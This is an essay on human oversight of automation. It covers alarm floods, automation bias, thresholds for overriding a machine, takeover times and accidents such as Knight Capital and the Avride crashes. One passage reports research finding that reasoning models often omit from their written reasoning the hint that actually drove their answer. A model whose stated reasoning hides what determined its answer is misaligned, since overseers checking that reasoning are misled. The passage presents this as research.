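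Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator that reproduced only the movement of the stabilizer, and used the results to approve the system. When the system failed in flight, the control column also shook and instruments disagreed. According to the NTSB, Boeing had rated the failure "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it expected pilots to respond promptly and correctly. This rating determined how strict the software's safety requirements would be.

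### Alarm floods

In connected systems, one fault often sets off many alarms, because each system that depends on the faulty part raises its own. Engineers in process industries call this an alarm flood. The classic example is the refinery explosion at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm had disrupted the plant that morning, and staff spent several hours trying to keep it running. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons then escaped from a broken pipe and exploded, injuring 26 people.

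*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes how a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. A valve light had misled the crew at Three Mile Island in much the same way. The report adds that the refinery's screens gave no proper overview of the process and that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, on average one every 2.4 seconds.

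Nobody can respond properly at that rate. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, describe an analysis of videos of operators handling simulated emergencies. An alarm took about 49 seconds to deal with on average. If people can work effectively for only 80% of the available time, as earlier research suggested, each alarm needs about a minute:

$$\frac{49\ \text{seconds}}{0.80} \approx 61\ \text{seconds}$$

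At this rate, the two operators at Milford Haven could have dealt with about 22 of their 275 alarms, or 8%. They would have had to pick out the important ones without time to read them all.

The equipment users' association EEMUA published a guide to alarm systems in 1999 and its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises the limits in the guide and two related standards. During steady operation, an operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes, which leaves time to assess the problem, act and see the process respond. After an upset, the operator should receive no more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The rate at Milford Haven was 25 times that limit. An alarm flood begins when the rate exceeds ten in ten minutes and lasts until it drops below five in ten minutes.

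Companies have found the limit for upsets much harder to meet. Reising and Montgomery collected records from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America. About a third met the limit for normal running. Only two came close to the limit for upsets, and those two may not have had a serious upset. At 24 consoles, the rate exceeded 100 alarms in ten minutes at least once. The companies mostly supplied data from their better consoles, so typical performance was probably worse. These records are more than 20 years old and do not show how refineries perform now.

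### Does more automation make failures worse?

The accidents above suggest that people who hand more work to a machine understand it less when it fails. Accidents are a poor test of this, because investigators do not study the flights on which the same automation prevented trouble. Engineers had long hoped that a medium amount of automation would give most of the benefits while keeping the operator sufficiently involved. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* noted that few experiments had tested this systematically and their results were mixed.

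Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a given stage of a task or takes over a later stage, such as choosing an action. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and usually had less work, but when the automation failed, they performed worse and had poorer situation awareness. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

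The harm was most likely to appear when a system went from analysing information to choosing an action. For example, a program that highlights a suspicious area on a scan leaves the radiologist to decide what it means, while one that recommends a biopsy does not. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that designers have to trade routine performance against performance after a failure. They counted the statistically significant results in each direction, so their analysis shows the pattern better than its size.

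Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the predicted trade-off would hold outside the laboratory, where participants are often novices doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic plant simulator and did not find it. Trained operators may keep track of a process they know well even when a machine is running it, and real plants give them colleagues and other sources of information to consult.

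Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argued that the simulated automation was a poor choice for the test, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that it assessed situation awareness badly. They added that the operators' own ratings partly supported the effect. They also thought the study might have been too small, which matters because a small study can easily miss a real difference. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, a standard test comparing 10 crews using high automation with 10 others using low automation would detect it less than 20% of the time.

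The reply weakens the claim that there is no trade-off, but it does not supply the missing evidence from real control rooms. Skraaning and Jamieson continued the argument in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), objecting that researchers usually study very simple failures, in which one automated function stops or gives a wrong answer. The 737 MAX supports their point, since MCAS worked as programmed while a sensor failed and several other systems raised alarms. But their objection applies to both sides of the trade-off, because more complicated failures could make experienced operators' knowledge more valuable or the loss of situation awareness more harmful.

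### Explanations from AI systems

The pilots of Flight 447 needed a message that gave the cause of their problems. Many AI systems can now produce an explanation for each answer, which an operator might use to find errors. An explanation helps only if it looks less convincing when the answer is wrong.

An experiment on chest X-rays suggests that explanations often do not help people notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose simulated patients. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, which was not a statistically significant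 improvement over the biased advice alone. Some of these images highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but most clinicians did not recognise the bias.

Written explanations can make people rely more on an AI system's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model, a system that generates text. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when it was no more accurate. People were better at judging whether answers were correct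 when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own level of confidence.

In terms of signal detection, an explanation that makes every answer more convincing moves the operator's criterion without improving their sensitivity. The operator in the earlier example caught 80% of faulty outputs with a criterion of 0.40. If persuasive explanations raised it to 1.0, they would catch only 60%. They would also raise fewer false alarms, so they might feel the explanations were helping. Sources, by contrast, let the operator check the answer against something outside the model. But this takes time, and people do not always use the evidence in front of them, as the heart-sound experiment with mismatched images showed.

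An explanation can also leave out what determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to questions and selecting cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. When these models omitted the hint, an operator could have checked every step of the written reasoning without discovering why the model chose its answer. Newer models may behave differently.

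## Deciding whether to overrule the machine

An operator who cannot find out why a system gave an answer may still have good reason to doubt it. A radiologist may see a faint shadow on a scan that the software has cleared, or a pilot may hear a warning that does not match the other instruments. Operators often have to follow or overrule the machine before they can settle the doubt, and either choice may be wrong.

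### How much doubt is enough

Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong, judged from everything the operator can see. Let $C_f$ be the cost of following a wrong output and $C_o$ the cost of a needless override, meaning one that rejects a correct output. Following the machine costs $p\,C_f$ on average and overriding it costs $(1-p)\,C_o$, so the operator should override when

$$p > \frac{C_o}{C_o + C_f}$$

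Suppose the radiologist can override the software's all-clear by ordering a second scan. If the patient is healthy, the scan wastes 5 units of time and money. If the radiologist accepts the all-clear and the patient has a tumour, the loss is 100. The threshold for overriding is therefore 5/105, or about 5%. If *p*, the probability that the all-clear is wrong, is 10%, the average loss is 10 from following the software and 4.5 from overriding it. The radiologist should order the scan, even though the software will be right nine times out of ten.

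A hospital that counts needless overrides may therefore mistake good judgement for bad. Suppose it reprimands radiologists for them, and a radiologist minds a reprimand as much as a loss of 45. Their personal $C_o$ rises to 50 and their threshold to 50/150, or 33%. At a *p* of 20%, they will follow the software, with an average loss to the patient and the hospital of 20, compared with 4 if they overrode it. Requiring operators to get permission to stop a system can discourage them in the same way.

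When evidence arrives gradually, an operator with a higher threshold waits longer to override. Suppose an operator starts with a *p* of 1%, and each new sign of trouble doubles the odds that the machine is wrong. They pass a 5% threshold after three signs but need six to pass 33%. If a sign appears every ten seconds, an operator whose threshold rises from 5% to 33% for fear of a reprimand overrides 30 seconds later, a delay far longer than the total time available in Tempe.

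The formula assumes that an override prevents the loss. If the operator's answer would also be wrong in half the cases where the machine is wrong, overriding prevents only half the loss, and the threshold rises to 5/55, or about 9%. Operators who have time can also check further before deciding.

Without evidence about a particular case, the machine's usual error rate is a reasonable starting value for *p*. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas targets. According to the report, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender early in the Gaza war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The Israeli military has denied using an AI system to identify militants. If the stakes were like the radiologist's, a 10% error rate would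 already exceed the threshold before anyone looked at an individual case. Routine approval would then be a mistake even if most recommendations were correct.

### The two errors of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss a problem the machine did not flag, despite other evidence. Psychologists call acting on wrong advice an error of commission, as when a radiologist sends a healthy patient for surgery because the software marked a tumour. Failing to act because the machine gave no warning is an error of omission, which a radiologist makes by accepting a false all-clear without looking closely.

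For *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that triggered no alert. When a false message reported an engine fire, they shut the engine down, although no other instrument supported the message. Many later remembered signs of a fire that had not been there. An honest operator may therefore mislead investigators by telling them that the evidence agreed with the machine.

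*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's performance with and without automation, which is hard to do in a simulator study with pilots. The participants were students doing a simplified flying task. Some had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses, and the rest had only the gauges. The researchers told participants that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, people who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without it. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, people followed it about 65% of the time. Following it was a plain mistake under the override rule, because reliable evidence against the advice was on the screen.

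In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Pairs made both errors as often as people working alone. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), people made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the earlier experiment with airline pilots, imposing accountability had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Employers who want this benefit have to hold people accountable for accuracy, because blaming them only for needless overrides makes them less willing to override the machine.

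### Clinicians and AI advice

Recent experiments have found errors of commission among clinicians who use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. One group saw correct advice from a language model on every case, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The physicians with the flawed advice scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. An AI that is wrong in half of all cases is unrealistically bad, but its errors should have been easier to suspect as a result.

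The comparison does not show how often a physician gave up a correct answer. Rosbach and colleagues measured this in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025). They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate in 7% of cases, but on average the experts did better with the AI. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make them more severe. Some physicians in the 2026 heart-sound study also gave up their own correct answers to follow wrong advice.

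People outside medicine make the same error. In one experiment with reasoning puzzles, reported in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), access to an AI raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. Using the AI also made people more confident, even after its errors, so most of them probably did not know that they were following a wrong answer. Defense One (2026) describes this research from the Wharton business school slightly differently, as evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people rely on a language model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. Someone clicking through an AI agent's approval prompts may also not know that they are approving a mistake.

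Results can be better when the clinician decides first and the AI raises objections. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) tested this in 39,849 patient visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI. A language model reviewed the clinician's notes and displayed a red warning if it detected a serious problem, which the clinician was free to ignore. Independent physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, and the study did not find a significant improvement in patients' health. Still, the clinicians were treating real patients, and the reduction in errors required many of them to accept that the AI was right.

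### Rejecting a machine that is right

On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the passenger jet's crew to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb, but the crew kept descending. The cargo plane's crew were also descending, following their own system, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. The rules then in force did not make clear whether crews should follow the controller or the system. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots should follow the system, so crews no longer have to choose between the two in the few seconds available.

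Seeing a machine make a mistake can also make people reject it too readily. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. But a high override rate does not by itself show that people are rejecting a machine too readily. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reported that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so rejecting them was reasonable.

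In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined the combined effect of following bad advice and rejecting good advice. Their meta-analysis covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They therefore usually fell short of what Gaube and colleagues call synergy.

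When people alone outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either. When the AI outperformed people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who know a subject well are probably better at telling when to trust their own answer.

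These experiments predate most current language models, so they are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. Later work suggests that the pattern persisted as the models improved. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 76%, against 74% for those who could not, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had it must have missed much of what it could offer. A system designed for closer collaboration did better in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), where clinicians who consulted it scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those using ordinary reference materials.

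Accuracy is an incomplete measure of oversight, however, because it counts every error equally. Consider again a physician who is right 80% of the time alone and an AI that is right 96% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. They examine 1,000 patients, of whom half are ill. A missed illness costs 100 and a needless follow-up costs 5:

| Who decides | Illnesses missed | Needless follow-ups | Accuracy | Total cost |
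|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 20 | 20 | 96% | 2,100 |
| Physician overrules the AI only when it says a patient is healthy | 4 | 116 | 88% | 980 |
| Physician overrules the AI at every disagreement | 100 | 100 | 80% | 10,500 |

When the physician and the AI disagree, the AI is wrong about 14% of the time. Dismissing a correct warning of illness counts as a loss of 100 and following a false one as a loss of 5. The physician should therefore overrule an all-clear if the chance that it is wrong is above 5%, but ignore a warning only if more than 95% sure that it is false. A 14% chance of error justifies overruling all-clears but not warnings. Overruling only the all-clears makes decisions less accurate but cuts the total loss by more than half. Physicians who always trust their own judgement do far more harm than good.

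### The Tesla crash in Katy, Texas

An operator can also override a machine without weighing its judgement. On 19 June 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 left a residential road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman who lived there. The driver said the car had been in self-driving mode. According to the NTSB's account the following month, quoted in ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance system, but then "manually overrode" it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car hit the house at more than 70 miles per hour (113 km/h), and the road's speed limit was 30 (48 km/h).

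Reuters' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026) describes these preliminary findings as support for Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash. They rule out the simplest explanation that blames the software, which is that it accelerated while the driver only watched. But the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the driver pressed the pedal. He may have meant to accelerate or mistaken the accelerator for the brake. Police had arrested him for manslaughter, and he had not entered a plea.

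The crash is weak evidence about how well people judge when to overrule a machine, because nobody has shown that the driver thought the system was making a mistake, or what the system would have done if he had left the pedal alone. The crash does show that an operator's power to override a system can itself be a hazard.

### Petrov and the Chinese ship

The best-known case of a person correctly overruling a machine took place in a Soviet bunker near Moscow in the early hours of 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty when the satellite early-warning system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Keating writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors. Petrov's own account is that he called headquarters to report a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the false alarms.

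Petrov said he doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, did not fully trust the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radar. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence, because radar could not yet have detected missiles so early in their flight. He judged the warning to be false, but told the BBC in 2013 that he had thought the odds were about even and had become certain only some 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

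If Petrov had dismissed a real attack, Soviet leaders would have lost minutes in which to respond, and if he had endorsed a false alarm, they might have launched their own missiles. If those mistakes were equally bad, the threshold for endorsing the alarm would be a 50% chance that the attack was real, which was about his estimate. The rarity of nuclear attacks gave him a stronger reason to dismiss it. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any night was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. About 99% of alarms would then be false. Nobody knows whether his endorsement would have led to a launch. The Russian mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several sources.

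In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, people further along the chain of command had to catch a machine's error. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on anonymous sources, describes a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also used AI to write up this conclusion in the military's usual format for such reports.

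Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report had "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement of what a boarding would have led to. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going.

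It is also unclear what made the officials look again. They may have done a routine check, noticed something odd in the report or been warned by someone who knew about the cargo. A routine check might catch the next such error, but the military might not get another tip. Three US senators demanded investigations into this and other reported failures of military AI, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

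Keating considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The analyst did act on wrong advice, but the published accounts don't establish whether the analyst had evidence against it or tried to check it. Petrov knew that his warning came from a new and unproven machine, whereas the officers who received the report had a document in a familiar format, which apparently made the chatbot's conclusion look like conventional intelligence. Anyone who did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have judged the report by the usual reliability of human analysts, and would have put *p* too low.

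## Acting in the time available

Every step of an intervention takes time, and a fast failure may allow less time than a competent operator needs. Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship just in time, when military aircraft were already in the air. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also reached largely the right conclusion, but too late to save themselves.

### The condition for success

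An intervention succeeds only if its four steps and the system's own response fit within the time budget:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{system}} < T_{\text{budget}}$$

The last term on the left, $t_{\text{system}}$, is the delay between the operator's input and its effect. On Qantas Flight 72, for example, the aircraft took about two seconds to respond to the captain's control stick. The budget ends when the correction must take effect, often well before the harm occurs. For a car heading towards an obstacle, it ends when the brakes must be fully on.

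An operator who relies on an alarm has only the time remaining when it sounds. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to respond.

### A car 60 metres from an obstacle

Suppose that an automated car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h or 45 mph) when it alerts its driver to a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², its stopping distance is

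$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 29\ \text{m}$$

The driver therefore has to start braking within the first 31 metres, which the car covers in about 1.6 seconds.

Most drivers need longer than that. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the interval between an alert, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first braking, steering or press of a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. It was shorter, 2.25 seconds, in the most urgent conditions, and longer, 3.61 seconds, when drivers were holding a phone or other device. The table applies these averages to the example:

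| Takeover time | Distance covered before braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 s (the most the driver can take) | 31 m | 60 m | 0 |
| 2.25 s (urgent conditions) | 45 m | 74 m | 50 km/h |
| 2.72 s (all conditions) | 54 m | 83 m | 65 km/h |
| 3.61 s (device in hand) | 72 m | 101 m | 72 km/h |

A driver with the average takeover time brakes for less than 6 metres before the collision, and one holding a phone collides before touching the brake. The calculation also overestimates how much drivers can slow down, because it assumes that the car brakes at full strength as soon as they touch the pedal. They might be able to steer around the obstacle, but only if there is free space beside them and they have time to check it.

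### Why the slowest responses matter most

If the alert came 83 metres from the obstacle, a driver with the average takeover time would just manage to stop, and anyone slower would crash. An average can therefore be a bad guide to safety, and comparing two groups of drivers by their averages can even make the less safe group look safer.

Suppose everyone in one group takes over in 3 seconds, while in another group 98% take 2 seconds and 2% take 20 because they are asleep or absorbed in something else. The second group is faster on average, at 2.36 seconds. But if an emergency allows 5 seconds, the second group will crash in 200 of 10,000 emergencies and the first group in none.

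Zhang and colleagues likewise note that outliers determine the risk of a collision. Their averages leave out the participants in some studies who never reacted. They found that the average and the spread of takeover times rise together (a correlation of 0.82), so a condition that slows the typical driver by a second is likely to slow the slowest drivers by more. The Tempe operator's longest look towards her phone lasted about ten times the average takeover time.

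### What lengthens a takeover

Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which makes it easier to tell what caused a delay. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average. Watching or reading something on a fixed screen added only 0.29 seconds, perhaps because the driver's hands were free. In the few studies that tested it, closed eyes added 1.19 seconds. Drivers took about 1.4 seconds longer to respond to an alert they could only see than to one they could hear or feel. Surrounding traffic added about half a second. Age had no consistent effect.

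Drivers were also about one second slower to take over the first time than the second. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, whereas a real emergency is usually the driver's first. Participants may also have been expecting something to happen, and drivers who could anticipate an alert responded about half a second sooner. On the other hand, only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and some people may respond less urgently in a simulator because it poses no danger. The results are therefore more reliable about what slows drivers down than about exactly how long they take.

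Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over when they had more time available. In one study with a 60-second countdown, they took nearly 20 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors and settle into position, while those with very little may take over quickly but brake or swerve dangerously. A carmaker that aimed only for short takeover times could therefore make takeovers worse.

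Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget because averages cannot show how often drivers would need longer. Two earlier reviews they summarise were less cautious. According to one, anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver; according to the other, 10 seconds is adequate. At 20 m/s, a car covers 140 metres in 7 seconds and 200 metres in 10, so it would have to detect a situation it cannot handle from that far away. It may not be able to do so in fog or glare. By July 2026, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had stepped up an investigation into this problem in Teslas. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the investigation concerns whether, in poor visibility, Full Self-Driving can fail to alert the driver in time to respond.

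### Diagnosis time in nuclear plants

Operators of nuclear plants usually have minutes or hours, but they also have much more to work out. The standard reference on their errors is Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann completed in 1983. Analysts use its estimates of human error to calculate the risk of an accident. One of them is a curve of diagnosis failure against time. It gives the chance that a control-room crew has still not correctly diagnosed an unusual event a certain time after noticing that something is wrong. These are the central estimates for a single event:

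| Minutes since the crew noticed | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (certain) |
| 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose a crew has 30 minutes to get cooling water to a reactor. Someone needs eight minutes to reach a valve and open it, and the water then takes two minutes to arrive. This leaves 20 minutes to diagnose the problem, and on this curve the crew will fail once in 100 such events. If the valve were ten minutes further away, the crew would have only ten minutes for the diagnosis and would fail once in ten.

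Swain and Guttmann relied on expert judgement for these figures because there were few measurements of crews diagnosing emergencies. Their margins of uncertainty are wide, running from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 at 30 minutes. The consultant Jeffrey Julius defends much of the handbook, but his paper *Is THERP Still Relevant after 60 Years?* (2022) lists the curve among the parts that need improvement and notes that it is described in the method itself as "wildly speculative".

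Later simulator experiments allow a partial check. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs*, analysed 18 diagnosis tasks that licensed crews had performed in modern digital control rooms. They counted a failure when a crew did not reach the right decision within the time available. Some of the tasks allowed the same time but had opposite results:

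| Time available | Failures on one task | Failures on another task | Chance of failure on the handbook's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0 of 7 crews | 7 of 7 crews | More than 10% |
| 32 minutes | 0 of 10 crews | 7 of 10 crews | About 0.1% |
| 100 minutes | 0 of 7 crews | 9 of 9 crews | Less than 0.01% |

Nine failures out of nine are hard to reconcile with a curve that predicts fewer than one in 10,000, even though the number of crews is small and researchers designed some of the scenarios to be difficult. Evidently, a crew's success depends on more than time. Kim and colleagues then adjusted the results for factors such as stress and teamwork, and combined them with the handbook's figures. Their updated curve still puts the chance of failure after 100 minutes at about 7 in 100,000, which is far too low for the task that all nine crews failed.

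More time helps a slow crew, but it may not help one that has settled on the wrong explanation. Jung (2024), in *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, examined 105 simulator runs by 12 crews. The crews took 5 to 10 minutes on average to complete the diagnosis procedures, depending on the emergency. Of the 15 errors Jung recorded, four were late diagnoses and 11 were wrong ones. All 15 happened in the types of emergency that included complicated versions with extra faults. The runs were part of a training programme, and instructors stepped in when a crew ran out of time, so some of these crews might have recovered by themselves. But the crew at Three Mile Island had more than two hours and still did not see what was wrong until a newcomer identified it.

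### A period with no operator action

Nuclear designers allow for slow diagnosis by building in a grace period, during which the plant stays safe without operator action. Under German rules, automatic systems must be able to control a design-basis accident, one that the plant is built to withstand, for the first 30 minutes. On the handbook's curve, the chance of a failed diagnosis falls from 1 in 10 at ten minutes to 1 in 1,000 at 30 minutes. Some newer reactors have much longer grace periods. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to keep the core cool for 72 hours after such an accident with no operator action or outside power, using gravity and natural circulation to move the water.

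American engineers wrote a similar principle into a draft standard, ANSI-N660, which set out how much time a designer must allow before relying on an operator to complete a safety action. If the action is needed sooner, it has to be automatic. In a simulator study for the NRC, 24 groups of operators from three electricity companies completed ten exercises, and their response times generally fell within the intervals that the draft allowed. Some responses may have taken longer, though, and a safety standard has to account for those too.

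Operators don't have to act during a grace period, but they still can. At Three Mile Island, the core would probably have survived if the crew had left the automatic emergency pumps alone. A grace period protects the plant when diagnosis is slow, but it prevents harm from a wrong diagnosis only if operators use the time to check their diagnosis before they intervene.

### Knight Capital

Some failures do more damage every minute they continue. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock-trading firms, began using new software on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician had forgotten to copy the new code to one of the servers. That server still contained an old trading function that Knight had stopped using years before, and the new orders switched it on. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but an earlier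 software change had disconnected the counter that triggered the stop.

In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30 a.m., Knight's system made about four million trades while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute, and needed a rescue from outside investors within days.

Knight's staff were at work throughout. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the first sign came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began emailing a group of employees an error message that named the old function. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. The firm therefore missed almost an hour and a half in which it could have prevented the entire loss.

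Once trading began, everyone could see that something was wrong, but no one knew what. Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system continued to trade. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses. Forty-five minutes is a short time to trace a software fault, but the system was making more than 1,000 trades a second, and the losses in that time were ruinous. Disconnecting the system first would have required far less understanding of the fault. According to the regulator, Knight had no adequate procedures to guide its staff in such an emergency.

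### The Avride investigation

In a more recent case, operators had only seconds to act. Avride's self-driving cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas with an operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 Avride crashes in Dallas and Austin, which caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation, estimates the fleet at 200 vehicles. Videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow down for stopped or slow traffic, and hitting stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. In all 16 crashes, the automated system was driving and an operator was supervising it.

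The Next Web's *Uber's robotaxi partner crashed 16 times in four months* reports that the operator tried to intervene in only one of the crashes. NHTSA's document does not include this figure. If the figure is correct, the operators may have been inattentive, trusted the car to handle the situation, or had no time to act. In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2026), Avride replied that most of the crashes happened at low speed and that other road users had triggered many of them.

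In August, Avride recalled the software on all 223 of its vehicles. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the car could swerve or change lanes towards another vehicle with little warning, which left the operator with "inadequate time to intervene effectively". Avride had already released updates between January and March that restricted such manoeuvres, and in July it began adding a collision warning for the operator. The warning will help only if it comes early enough, since a car that steers abruptly into the next lane may hit another vehicle before an alert operator can respond.

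Avride's explanation is plausible for the lane changes, though the company has an interest in presenting the problem as already fixed. It is less convincing for the other crashes, because an operator can often see a stopped vehicle or a protruding object several seconds ahead. Operators in those crashes may have struggled to decide when to stop trusting the car, since waiting to see whether it will brake uses up the time budget.

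NHTSA's list of 16 crashes doesn't show how often operators failed, because, like airline accident records, it leaves out every crash that they prevented. The investigation is consistent with a success rate of 20%, if operators prevented four other crashes, or 99%, if they prevented 1,584.

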